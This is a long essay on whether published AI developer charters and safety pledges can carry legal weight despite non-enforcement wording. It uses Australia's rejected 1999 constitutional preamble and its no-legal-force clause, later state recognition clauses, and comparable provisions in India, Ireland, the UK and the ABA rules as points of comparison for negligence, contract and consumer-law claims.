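# Non-enforceable AI developer charters, Australia's 1999 preamble and the standard of reasonable care

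## What a published AI developer charter is and how liability is decided

An AI developer charter is a document in which a company that builds AI systems publicly states how it or its models will behave. Charters go by many names, including constitution, model specification, safety framework and joint commitment. Some may carry a non-enforcement clause, a sentence in or attached to the document declaring that it has no legal force or creates no legal rights. Such clauses predate the AI industry. The constitutional preamble that Australians voted down in 1999 would have come with one.

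Suppose a developer publishes a charter on its website promising to test every new model for dangerous faults before release, and adds that the promise is not legally enforceable. It then falls behind schedule and releases one model without the test. A logistics firm uses the model to direct warehouse machinery, the model sends an unsafe command to a conveyor, and a worker loses two fingers. The worker has never read the charter, has no contract with the developer and did not choose the software. Whether the worker's lawyer can put the promise before a court, and what the court can do with it, depends partly on the charter's wording but more on which branch of law the worker sues under.

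Disputes about hurried testing have already come up. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 2026) relays a New York Times report about OpenAI and a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newspaper, staff concerns about model cybersecurity went unheeded months before the hack, and executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

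### The main kinds of charter

A mission charter sets out what a company is for. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. Its best-known promise is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The text is about a page long, repeats the word "commit", and does not mention courts, enforcement or legal rights.

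Documents on model behaviour are far longer. Anthropic's current example, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is dated January 21, 2026. It describes the values and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models, and calls itself the "final authority" on that vision. It also acknowledges that Claude may not live up to the document because training is imperfect, that some specialised models fall outside it, and that the company expects to revise it. It comes closest to addressing its legal status in a passage on the title, where Askell and colleagues write that they do not intend the word "constitution" to "imply some kind of rigid legal document", and add that legal constitutions need not be rigid either. This explains the choice of word but does not deny that the text could have legal consequences.

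The constitution contains both hopes and promises. Most of it describes what Anthropic hopes Claude will be, and such hopes are hard to break. But Askell and colleagues also write that Anthropic "will be open" about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, and that it has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models it has deployed, with narrow exceptions. These are promises about the company's own conduct, and an outsider can check whether it keeps them.

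Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a more suitable version for them. His objection is about transparency, but it also matters legally because some claims require proof that people read a statement and relied on it.

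OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. It sets out how OpenAI intends its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business building on the model and an ordinary user want different things. The word "intends" has some legal significance, because a company that describes a target promises less than one that guarantees a result.

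Frontier safety frameworks cover the most capable models and the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. They come closest to the promise in the warehouse case because they tie particular tests and safeguards to particular levels of capability. Anthropic has two. The first is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy" on its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated in July 2026. The second is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which is its compliance document for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and for other regulatory requirements. Because the two overlap in subject, one company can make similar statements about the same risk in a document it calls voluntary and in one it wrote to satisfy a statute.

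Joint pledges, which several companies sign together, usually with a government, have multiplied. The model for them was the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Signatories promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for all major public releases of new models within scope, which covered only models more powerful overall than the company's most advanced existing one. The text describes the commitments as voluntary and consistent with existing law, and says the companies intend them to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. It contains no non-enforcement clause.

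OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a successor on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four points centered on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and CBS News called the controls voluntary in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

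The Paris Call followed on November 9. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build in ways of shutting models down, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A second qualifier, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", follows in the same sentence. A company that skipped an outside evaluation could rely on either qualifier before the question of legal force arose. The declaration does not specify whether it is legally binding, although the Dutch government classifies it as a "diplomatic statement". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that the United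 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Published copies of the same declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies and leaves the statement open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, from a day later, lists nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. "Verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but is absent from the Canadian one. A court deciding what a company promised, and when, would first have to settle which text the company signed.

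The newest joint pledge is the Dumfries House Principles of December 4, 2026, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as a framework for a "human-centred approach". In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories and adds that it is unclear whether the ten principles are binding. The foundation says they are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). That statement leaves open whether an injured person could cite the principles in a lawsuit.

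Clauses as blunt as the one in the warehouse case are rarer than one might expect. Developers and governments mostly use softer words, which are less conclusive about whether a promise is enforceable than they seem. "Voluntary" means that nobody forced the company to make the promise, but contracts are voluntary too, and courts enforce them. "Binding" can be just as loose. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force and the developers have agreed on "binding" deadlines under the September accord, with safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships due by December 31 and internal controls and review committees by January 31, 2027. The consequences for a company that misses them are unknown.

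### The elements of negligence

A person who wants compensation from a court needs a cause of action, a legal ground on which to sue. For the warehouse worker, the obvious one is negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm, which does not require a promise. In common-law countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the person suing (the plaintiff) must establish four things and show that the disputed facts are more likely than not to be true.

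The first is duty, which means the law must recognise that the developer is obliged to take care for people in the worker's position. Judges decide this, largely by asking whether harm to such people was foreseeable and whether the relationship between the parties justifies liability. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the British case behind much of the modern law, the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who fell ill after drinking its ginger beer, even though a friend had bought it for her. The worker's claim therefore doesn't fail merely because the worker has no contract with the AI developer. American courts generally start from a duty of reasonable care wherever a defendant's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, then consider whether an exception applies.

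Next comes breach. The standard of care is the conduct that the law requires of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, and a defendant who falls below it is in breach. The test is objective. A developer that sincerely believed its shortcut was fine can still be in breach, and a developer that fell short of its own very high ambitions may have done all that reasonable care demands. Judge Learned Hand put the underlying comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose: a defendant is careless if

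B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, P is best read as the drop in probability that the precaution buys. Suppose the skipped test costs $300,000 and would have cut the chance of a $40 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. The test is worth 0.015 × $40 million, or $600,000, which is twice its price, so skipping it looks careless. Courts seldom have such figures and rarely do the sum. They do ask what precautions the defendant knew of, what those would have cost and how bad the danger was, and a developer's published account of its own testing plainly bears on that.

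Many claims about skipped precautions fail on causation. The worker has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. This requires showing that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have repaired the model or held it back. If no test available at the time could have detected the fault, the omission made no difference, however careless it was. The injury must also be among the risks that made the conduct careless, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. Here the developer would probably argue that the logistics firm broke the chain of causation by connecting the model to heavy machinery without a safety cut-off.

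The last element of negligence is damage. Bodily injury and broken property count, but purely financial loss often does not, and disappointment at a broken public promise never does by itself. If a developer skips its test and no one is harmed, no one can sue it in negligence.

### Contract, product liability and public enforcement

Three other routes lead to liability, and each asks something different about the same events.

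| Route | Who brings the case | What they must show | Does the developer's care matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | Duty, breach, causation, damage | Yes, it is the central issue |
| Contract | A party to the agreement | A binding promise and a failure to perform it | Usually not |
| Strict product liability | The injured person | A defect in a product, which caused the injury | Not in principle |
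| Public enforcement | A regulator or prosecutor | A violation of a statute | It depends on the statute |

Contract law enforces promises as such, but it is a poor fit for the worker's claim over a broken charter because the worker agreed to nothing with the developer. The logistics firm is better placed, since it accepted the developer's terms of service. It would still have to show that the testing promise was part of the bargain and that the parties meant it to be legally binding. The developer's sentence about unenforceability is direct evidence against that intention. Its relevance to a negligence claim is much less obvious, because the duty in negligence comes from the general law.

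Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect hurt someone, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. This differs less from negligence in practice than in principle, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing its risks with those of a feasible alternative. Strict product liability covers software only if software counts as a product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines it as one, but American law is less settled.

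All three of those routes are private suits, in which a person who has suffered a loss chooses to sue, usually asks for money, and can settle. In public enforcement, a regulator acts for the public under powers granted by a legislature, and often needs no victim. Consumer law matters most for charters because it prohibits deception, meaning a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In the warehouse case, a regulator could in principle pursue the developer before the conveyor moved, on the ground that customers bought a model they wrongly believed the developer had tested. It could seek an order to change the practice and, under some statutes, a penalty. Compensation for the worker would be a separate matter.

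Private plaintiffs can sometimes also sue under a statute. After the Hugging Face breach, Duball reports, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. They rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that it is not a sufficient defence that the incident was autonomous. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and cited uncertainty over which laws apply to harms from chatbots.

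At the September signing, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal agency policing deception in American commerce. The omission may reflect the administration's priorities, but Congress gave the commission its authority by statute, and an accord between the White House and six companies cannot take it away.

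## Australia's 1999 preamble and the clause that would have barred courts from using it

A constitution binds courts and can therefore limit what they do, unlike an accord between a government and private companies. In 1999 the Australian government proposed adding a new preamble to the Constitution, an introductory statement of national values, along with a clause that would have denied the preamble legal force and barred courts from using it to interpret the law. Voters rejected the whole proposal on November 6, 1999, so neither the new preamble nor the clause became part of the Constitution. The clause was far blunter than the usual wording of AI charters, and constitutional lawyers argued at length about whether judges could have got around it.

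### Why the 1998 convention wanted a clause

Australia's Constitution is one section of a British statute of 1900, and the existing preamble belongs to that statute rather than to the Constitution itself. The preamble records that the people of five colonies have agreed to unite under the Crown. It omits Western Australia, which had not yet voted to join, and does not mention Aboriginal people or Torres Strait Islanders.

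A preamble creates no rights or duties by itself, but a judge may consult it when deciding what the rest of a law means. Australian judges have disagreed about how freely they may do so. Twomey (2011), in *The Preamble and Indigenous Recognition*, illustrates the disagreement with *Wacando v Commonwealth*, a 1981 case in the High Court, Australia's highest court. Chief Justice Gibbs held that a preamble cannot narrow the meaning of a section whose words are plain. Justice Mason thought a judge could still look to the preamble for a statute's purpose. Twomey points out that the question matters more for a constitution than for an ordinary statute, because constitutional language is general and judges more often find ambiguities in it that a preamble might resolve.

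In February 1998 a Constitutional Convention met in Canberra to consider whether Australia should become a republic. *A 21st Century Constitutional Preamble* (Winckel, 2001) describes it as the first such convention to support a new preamble. Delegates wanted the text to affirm the rule of law and acknowledge Aboriginal peoples and Torres Strait Islanders as the country's original occupants and custodians. They also put forward equality before the law, gender equality and continuing Indigenous rights for consideration.

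Some people feared that judges would derive enforceable rights from these phrases. Australia has no national bill of rights, a list of rights that courts can enforce against Parliament. Suppose a preamble affirmed equality, and someone challenged a statute that treated two groups differently. The High Court might hold that the Constitution, read in light of its preamble, implies a guarantee of equality, and strike the statute down. Parliament could not reverse that ruling with an ordinary law, because only another referendum can change the Constitution. Australians would have acquired part of a bill of rights without voting for one. Twomey calls this the "Trojan horse theory of the preamble".

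Some foreign cases supported the theory. France's Constitutional Council used an aspirational preamble to strike down legislation, and India's Supreme Court held that aspects of the Indian preamble could not be changed by constitutional amendment. Some people also appeared to want Australia's preamble to have legal effect. Jeremy Webber, a legal scholar whom Twomey quotes, thought that some delegates saw a reference to equality as a way to get a bill of rights, and he objected to creating one "by stealth".

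Australian case law gave the fear much less support. In *Leeth v Commonwealth* (1992), Justices Deane and Toohey referred to the existing preamble while arguing for an implied constitutional guarantee, but they dissented on the point. The High Court confirmed in *Kruger v Commonwealth* (1997) that it had never accepted their reasoning. Winckel adds that even Deane and Toohey used the preamble in an ordinary way, as context for the Act. She considers the implication they drew from the Constitution itself to be the unorthodox step.

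She traces the non-enforcement clause to a speech by Greg Craven, a law professor and delegate, who called the preamble "the lymph gland of the Constitution" because it would pump values through the whole document. Craven failed to persuade his own working group, but another delegate, Michael Lavarch, took up the warning and suggested a clause to "quarantine the legal effect of the preamble". The convention resolved that drafters should avoid wording with implications for constitutional interpretation, and that Chapter III, which deals with the courts, should state that the preamble must not be used to interpret the other provisions.

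The clause, placed elsewhere in the Constitution, was also meant to contain the legal risk so that drafters could make the preamble as broad and aspirational as they liked. An earlier proposal had relied on careful drafting alone, and Twomey reports a concern that this would restrict the preamble's language.

### Howard, Murray and the Democrats

Prime Minister John Howard opposed a republic but supported the preamble. *With Hope in God, the Prime Minister and the Poet* (McKenna, Simpson and Williams 2001) is the main source for this account of its drafting. In February 1999 the governing parties' members of Parliament agreed to put the preamble to voters as a separate question from the republic. They wanted it to mention God, democracy, prior Aboriginal occupation and the equality of men and women before the law, provided that it was not justiciable, meaning that courts could not rule on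 it. Howard then wrote a draft with the poet Les Murray.

John Howard released the draft preamble on March 23, 1999. In the accompanying statement, *Preamble to the Constitution* (Howard, 1999), he promised a clause "declaring that the preamble has no legal force or effect" and ruling out its use in interpreting the Constitution. *Preamble Referendum* (1999), the government's explanatory statement for the first bill, described a wider ban that also covered interpreting any other law in force in Australia.

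The draft valued "independence as dearly as mateship", and women's groups disliked the phrase because they took "mateship" to refer to men. Indigenous leaders, whom Howard had not consulted, objected that the draft acknowledged their peoples' long habitation of the land but not their custodianship of it. The government received almost 700 submissions. Howard would not use "custodianship", and Twomey reports that he was concerned about its legal implications. This concern suggests he was not sure that the clause would entirely prevent courts from using the preamble.

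By April, Howard was threatening to drop the project. It revived after July 1, when the Australian Democrats, a small party, gained the balance of power in the Senate. Howard negotiated a new version with Aden Ridgeway, a Democrat senator and an Indigenous Australian. The new version left out mateship, upheld "freedom, tolerance, individual dignity and the rule of law", and honoured Aborigines and Torres Strait Islanders for their "deep kinship with their lands". Indigenous leaders asked the government to withdraw the question, again citing a lack of consultation. The bill entered Parliament on August 11 and passed the next day, without a committee inquiry. Murray complained that political compromise had turned his words into "mush".

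### The two limbs of section 125A

The bill would have inserted the clause into the Constitution as section 125A. The clause stated that the preamble "has no legal force" and told courts not to consider it when they interpreted the Constitution or any other Australian law, whether federal, state or territorial.

The first limb would have prevented anyone from relying on the preamble as a source of rights or obligations. This would mostly have confirmed the existing position, since preambles have no such force under the ordinary rules. The second limb would have changed the position by barring the preamble's use in interpretation, the one legal role that courts allow a preamble.

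The convention wanted to keep the preamble out of constitutional interpretation only. McKenna and colleagues read section 125A as also barring its use in interpreting ordinary statutes and developing the common law, the law judges make through their decisions. They find this ironic because supporters of a limiting clause had told doubters at the convention that those other uses would remain available.

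The old preamble would have stayed, with no clause restricting its use. Judges could therefore have kept consulting a colonial text of 1900 while ignoring one that voters would have approved in 1999. Winckel also noticed a drafting flaw, which was that "The preamble to this Constitution" could at first sight have meant either text. She expected courts to resolve this by looking at the section's purpose.

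### What the official pamphlet told voters

Every elector received a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, written by members of Parliament. In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Your official Referendum pamphlet* (1999), supporters of the preamble asked whether it would have any legal force and answered "No." They quoted section 125A and told voters that it would "ensure that the preamble has no legal effect". They did not mention the fear of a bill of rights or explain why a statement of shared values needed such a clause.

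Peter Andren, an independent member of Parliament, wrote the opposing case alone. Labor had voted against the bill but decided not to campaign against it, fearing that a fight over the preamble would hurt the campaign for a republic. Andren called the referendum question misleading because a Yes vote would also approve section 125A. The sample ballot paper in the pamphlet supports his claim, since it described the proposed law only as one "to insert a preamble".

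Andren also told voters that the experts disagreed. Sir Harry Gibbs, a former Chief Justice, thought the preamble might have considerable legal force despite the clause. George Williams, a constitutional lawyer, thought judges rarely used preambles and could not derive rights from them. Andren asked how anyone could vote for the preamble if the lawyers could not agree. He added that Howard's refusal to mention custodianship suggested that the government shared Gibbs's doubts.

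Andren wrote that the clause had "no precedent", which was nearly true. Winckel found one provision like it, in a former constitution of the Seychelles. The Irish and Indian clauses that defenders of the idea had cited keep courts from enforcing lists of policy principles and do not concern preambles.

### The defeat on November 6, 1999

An amendment to the Australian Constitution needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in most of the states. The preamble won neither, and the Australian Electoral Commission's *Key results* (2011) records no majority for it in any state or territory. Nationally, 39.34% voted Yes and 60.66% voted No. Support ranged from 32.81% in Queensland to 43.61% in the Australian Capital Territory. The proposal for a republic lost on the same day by a smaller margin, with 54.87% voting No.

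McKenna and colleagues conclude that section 125A appears to have had "little or no impact" on the vote, because there was too little discussion or media coverage for the public to notice it. They attribute the preamble's defeat mainly to a listless campaign, the lack of public consultation and arguments against the republic spreading to the preamble question. The government gave the two republic campaigns A$15 million between them and gave the preamble campaigns nothing. In polls, support for the preamble fell from above 50% in mid-September to 38% by early November. Howard blamed the defeat on "apathy or ignorance".

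Winckel lists the clause among the proposal's four key flaws, but she objects to it as policy and offers no evidence that it changed votes.

### Was the clause worth having?

George Winterton, a constitutional lawyer and convention delegate, gave the main defence of the clause. He argued that a preamble is meant for the whole community, not only the High Court. He thought that if a statement of civic values can educate people and bring them together, denying it legal effect is "a small price to pay". On this view, little is lost because most of the preamble's value lies outside the courts, and the clause reassures voters who would otherwise reject the statement for fear of how judges might use it.

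Winckel disagreed that the clause was necessary or that its drawbacks were small. Australian courts already had rules limiting the effect of preambles, such as the rule that a preamble cannot override equally clear text, and she saw little evidence that the High Court would abandon them. She argued that the clause would "create an impression of defensiveness and insincerity" and lend credibility to exaggerated fears about what preambles can do. Winterton had argued that the clause would free the government to write a unifying preamble, but Winckel replied that the government had written a divisive one anyway.

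Twomey's article gives some reason to doubt that the clause was unnecessary. The High Court may have paid the old preamble little attention because it was outdated and sat outside the Constitution proper. Judges might have given more weight to a new preamble that was inside the Constitution and recently approved by voters. The court's past restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it would have treated a new preamble than Winckel supposed, but this doesn't answer her point about insincerity.

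That point was especially serious for Indigenous Australians, because recognising them was one of the main reasons for having a preamble. Twomey quotes Megan Davis and Zrinka Lemezina, who called a preamble followed immediately by such a clause "disingenuous". They argued that it would push Indigenous people to the "legal and political fringes" and make the recognition meaningless for many of them.

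Another critic, Alex Reilly, thought it illogical for a people to assert values and then ensure that nobody could enforce them. Twomey disagreed, arguing that an aspiration expresses a wish to reach a goal and does not assert that anyone has reached it or that a court should compel them to. She would accept a preamble with or without legal effect, provided that voters chose knowingly. Her argument works well for values such as tolerance but less well for a statement that its author will do a particular thing. AI charters such as Anthropic's constitution contain both kinds of statement.

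The government appointed the Expert Panel on Constitutional Recognition of Indigenous Australians to advise on changing the national Constitution. In *Recognising Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples in the Constitution* (2012), the panel agreed with the critics. It concluded, in a passage Twomey quotes, that no statement of recognition should come with a "no legal effect" clause, because that would amount to "a giving and taking at the same time" and suggest an empty gesture.

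The panel was still worried about unintended legal consequences, so it proposed attaching the words of recognition to a single new power, section 51A, under which Parliament could make laws about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The words could then guide courts in interpreting that power without affecting how they read the rest of the Constitution. Twomey was unsure that courts would accept this. Under Gibbs's approach in *Wacando*, introductory words could not narrow a power granted in plain terms.

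### Could judges have got round it?

Leslie Zines, a leading constitutional scholar, doubted that barring courts from using the preamble would achieve much. In a passage that McKenna and colleagues quote, he observed that judges could find "those very values or aspirations to be community values" in other ways, such as through their own experience or intuition. He was writing about the convention's narrower proposal, but McKenna and colleagues think his argument applies equally to section 125A.

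If voters had approved the preamble, a judge might later have had to choose between two readings of an ambiguous statute, only one of which respected religious tolerance. Section 125A would have stopped the judge from citing the word "tolerance" in the preamble. But the judge could still have concluded from earlier cases and general knowledge that Australians value tolerance, and chosen the tolerant reading for that reason. Similarly, when a developer denies its charter legal force, a court can still learn from other sources that careful developers run the tests the charter describes.

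Winckel thought the clause would make judicial reasoning less transparent. The High Court already discussed democracy, federalism and the rule of law, all of which the new preamble would have mentioned. A judge who relied on one of them and tried to comply with the clause might have felt obliged to add that the idea did not come from the preamble.

McKenna and colleagues also report that Gibbs suggested a different way around the clause. He argued that even with section 125A in force, a preamble might serve as evidence that the statements in it were true. Neither limb of the section mentioned this evidentiary use. Gibbs had in mind native title, the legal recognition of Indigenous people's traditional rights in land. Courts in native title cases must make findings about a community's history and its connection to a place, and a preamble that described that connection might help a claimant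 prove it.

Such evidence could also hurt a claimant. Winterton had warned that a constitutional statement that Aboriginal people were dispossessed might be used against those who needed to show continuous occupation. But Winckel noted that a statement does not become true merely because a preamble recites it, so the preamble would have been one piece of evidence among others, which a court could accept or reject.

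Gibbs's last suggestion was that a preamble might create "legitimate expectations" similar to those recognised in *Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Teoh* (1995). In that case, the High Court held that when Australia ratifies a treaty, people may legitimately expect officials to take it into account in their decisions, unless the government indicates otherwise. McKenna and colleagues found Gibbs's suggestion unlikely, because the court had accepted that an express denial of legal significance would undermine an expectation, and section 125A was such a denial. A disclaimer is most effective against claims of this kind because it changes what people can reasonably expect. It has less effect on a claim that rests on a fact, since it cannot change the fact.

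McKenna and colleagues thought that, overall, the clause would have worked, because its language was broad and clear and a judge who ignored it would have risked personal criticism and a loss of public confidence in the courts. They expected the preamble to have no more than a "marginal or trivial impact" on the law. Their argument is persuasive about judges who might have defied the clause openly, but it does not really answer Zines's point that a judge could obey the clause and reach the same result by other means.

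### The clauses that state parliaments passed

After the referendum, Australian states took up the idea in their own constitutions, which their parliaments can usually amend without a popular vote. Victoria was the first. Its *Constitution (Recognition of Aboriginal People) Act 2004* added a section recognising Aboriginal people as the land's original custodians, a word Howard had refused to use. The section also contained a non-enforcement clause, which Langton (2010) reproduces.

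Gavin Jennings, the state's minister for Aboriginal affairs, recalled in SBS's *Consitutional Recognition for Indigenous Victorians* that the Commonwealth had contemplated a similar provision but "lost the momentum and didn't proceed with that". This understates what happened, because the Commonwealth took its proposal to a referendum and lost.

Queensland and New South Wales followed in 2010, and South Australia in 2013, the year after the Expert Panel had advised against such clauses at the national level. Their operative words are these:

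| State | Wording on rights and lawsuits | Wording on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria (2004) | Parliament does not intend "to create in any person any legal right" or to "give rise to any civil cause of action" | Nor does it intend "to affect in any way the interpretation" of the state's constitution or of "any other law in force in Victoria" |
| Queensland (2010) | In the preamble, Parliament does not "create in any person any legal right" or provide grounds for "any civil cause of action" | Nor does it "affect in any way the interpretation" of the state's constitution or of "any other law in force" in Queensland |
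| New South Wales (2010) | Nothing in the section "creates any legal right or liability", or affects "any civil cause of action or right to review an administrative action" | Nor does anything in it affect "the interpretation of any Act or law in force in New South Wales" |
| South Australia (2013) | "The Parliament does not intend this section to have any legal force or effect" | No separate wording |

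The Queensland Parliament's *Constitution (Preamble) Amendment Act 2010* (2010) closely followed the Victorian model but applied it to a true preamble. The notes to the Queensland Parliament's *Constitution (Preamble) Amendment Bill 2009* (2009) describe the text as "an aspirational statement" and say that Parliament did not intend it as an aid to interpretation.

The New South Wales clause is more thorough because its list also covers liability and the right to have a court review a government decision (NSW Parliament, 2010). Claims based on legitimate expectations normally arise in such reviews, so the added words would block the argument that Gibbs had borrowed from *Teoh*. The South Australian Parliament replaced the list with one general denial, close to the first limb of section 125A. A general denial is harder to avoid on a technicality, but courts must still work out what counts as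 a "legal effect".

The Victorian and South Australian clauses state what Parliament intends, whereas section 125A would have barred courts from using the preamble. The difference matters little for a legislature, because courts interpret statutes to give effect to its intention. It matters more for a private company, which cannot order a judge to disregard its charter, although its stated intention can count in a contract dispute.

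AUSPUBLAW's *2016 the year of substantive progress* (February 2016) counted five states whose constitutions recognised Aboriginal people. Four of them had "no legal effect" clauses. The exception was Western Australia, which had amended its preamble in 2015.

The states had less reason for caution. Twomey observes that if a court read too much into a recognition provision, the state parliament could in most cases pass a law to reverse the decision. Victoria tried to make its section harder to change by requiring a three-fifths majority in both houses, but she doubts that this requirement is legally effective. Her article discusses the Victorian, Queensland and New South Wales clauses but cites no court decision that applied any of them, and two of the three dated only from 2010.

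## Four legal effects that a non-enforcement clause can deny

Three of the four Australian state clauses list what they deny. The lists are useful because "legal force" covers at least four ways a document can affect a court case, and a clause that removes one may leave the others in place.

### Suing, interpreting, proving and relying

Some documents give a person a right to sue. If a contract requires delivery by Friday and the goods arrive on Monday, the buyer can sue on the contract alone.

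A document can also guide the interpretation of other law, as a preamble does when a judge consults it. In *First Words* (2001), McKenna, Simpson and Williams call this the "justiciable aspect" of a preamble and distinguish it from the symbolic aspect. Twomey quotes a global survey by the legal scholar Liav Orgad, who found that courts increasingly rely on constitutional preambles as sources of law.

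Evidentiary use means using a document to prove facts. In a negligence claim, a safety manual can help prove which dangers and precautions the defendant knew about, even if the manual does not affect the meaning of any law.

Finally, a document can count as a statement on which others may rely. The author must have told people something that they acted on, or were likely to act on. Consumer law protects such people from deception, and the doctrine of estoppel can hold a person to a promise that someone else has reasonably acted on.

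Suppose a town council publishes a parks policy with a clause stating that it gives nobody a right to sue. The policy promises wheelchair users access to every part of the park. A by-law bans "vehicles" from the lawns, and a warden fines a woman for crossing one in her powered wheelchair. She cannot sue under the policy, but when she contests the fine, the court may read "vehicles" in light of the policy and conclude that the word doesn't cover wheelchairs. The council then adds a clause saying that nobody may use the policy to interpret its by-laws. Later, a swing breaks and injures a child. The policy mentions that the bolts on the swings wear out within a year. The child's lawyer can still use the policy to help prove that the council knew about the bolts, because this doesn't require interpreting a by-law.

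Suppose a ferry company's website promises that the crew checks every life jacket daily, and adds that the page is not evidence of what a careful ferry operator would do. The crew actually checks once a month. A family chooses this ferry over a cheaper one because of the promise. If they complain that the company misled them, they need the page to prove what the company told them. The added sentence doesn't prevent that use, because it only covers what a careful operator would do.

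The effects are partly connected. A court can learn what a company promised only if someone presents the promise as evidence, so a clause that kept a document out of court altogether would also defeat most claims based on relying on it, though clauses that broad are rare.

### Five official clauses compared

Official drafters have made different choices about which of these effects to deny. Article 37 of India's Constitution defines the legal status of the Directive Principles of State Policy, a list of social and economic goals. India took the idea from Ireland, where Article 45 of the 1937 Constitution sets out similar goals. Section 38(7) of the UK's *Road Traffic Act 1988* deals with the Highway Code, the official book of rules and advice for road users. Most US states have based their rules of legal ethics on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Paragraph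 20 of the Scope section covers the use of the Model Rules in lawsuits.

| Instrument | Legal force or right to sue | Interpretive use | Evidentiary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 125A, Australia (rejected in 1999) | Denied: "has no legal force" | Denied: "shall not be considered in interpreting" the Constitution or other law | Not mentioned |
| Article 37, India | Denied: "shall not be enforceable by any court" | Not mentioned, but the principles are "nevertheless fundamental in the governance of the country" | Not mentioned |
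| Article 45, Ireland | Denied: "shall not be cognisable by any Court" under the Constitution | Denied on a literal reading, though an Irish judge has allowed it | Not mentioned |
| Section 38(7), United Kingdom | A breach "shall not of itself" make anyone liable to criminal proceedings; civil claims not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed: a breach may help "to establish or negative any liability" |
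| Scope, paragraph 20, American Bar Association | Denied: a violation "should not itself give rise to a cause of action" | Not mentioned | Allowed: a violation "may be evidence of breach" |

Only section 125A expressly denies interpretive use. The two instruments that mention evidence both allow evidentiary use. None of the five addresses statements on which the public may rely. The words "relied upon" in section 38(7) refer to a party relying on a breach of the Code in court, which is evidentiary use.

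### Unenforceable principles in India and Ireland

In *Unni Krishnan v State of Andhra Pradesh* (1993), a dispute over the fees that private colleges could charge, the Indian Supreme Court had to consider whether Indians had a right to education. The enforceable part of the Constitution did not then mention one, but the court held that Article 21's protection of life and personal liberty included it. The court then used the Directive Principles to decide how far the right extended. Under one principle, the state was to try to provide free schooling for all children until the age of fourteen, and the court held that every child had a right to free education up to that age. Drawing on another principle, it held that any right beyond that age depended on what the state could afford.

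Formally, the judges had not enforced a Directive Principle. They based the right on Article 21 and used the principles only to work out what Article 21 meant. Yet the limit of that enforceable right was a number taken from the principles, which no court could enforce. This is easier to justify than it may look, because the second half of Article 37 obliges the state to apply the principles when making laws.

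Article 45 of the Irish Constitution is harder to get around. It leaves the application of its principles in making laws "exclusively" to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. In *Murtagh Properties v Cleary* (1972), a trade union picketed a pub company's premises to stop it employing women behind the bar, and the company asked the High Court for an order against the picket. Article 45 refers to men and women equally having the right to an adequate means of livelihood, and Justice Kenny had to decide whether he could consider it at all.

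He decided that he could, because he read the article as barring courts from reviewing how parliament applied the principles when it made laws, but not from consulting them to decide whether a right existed under another article. Article 40.3 protects personal rights that the Constitution doesn't list. Kenny held that these included a right to earn a living without discrimination on the ground of sex, and he granted the order.

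This was a narrow reading of broad words, and another judge could have taken the ban more literally. Section 125A would have left less room for such a reading because it expressly mentioned interpretation. The Irish case still shows how a judge who wants to use a text will look for a use that the drafter forgot to forbid.

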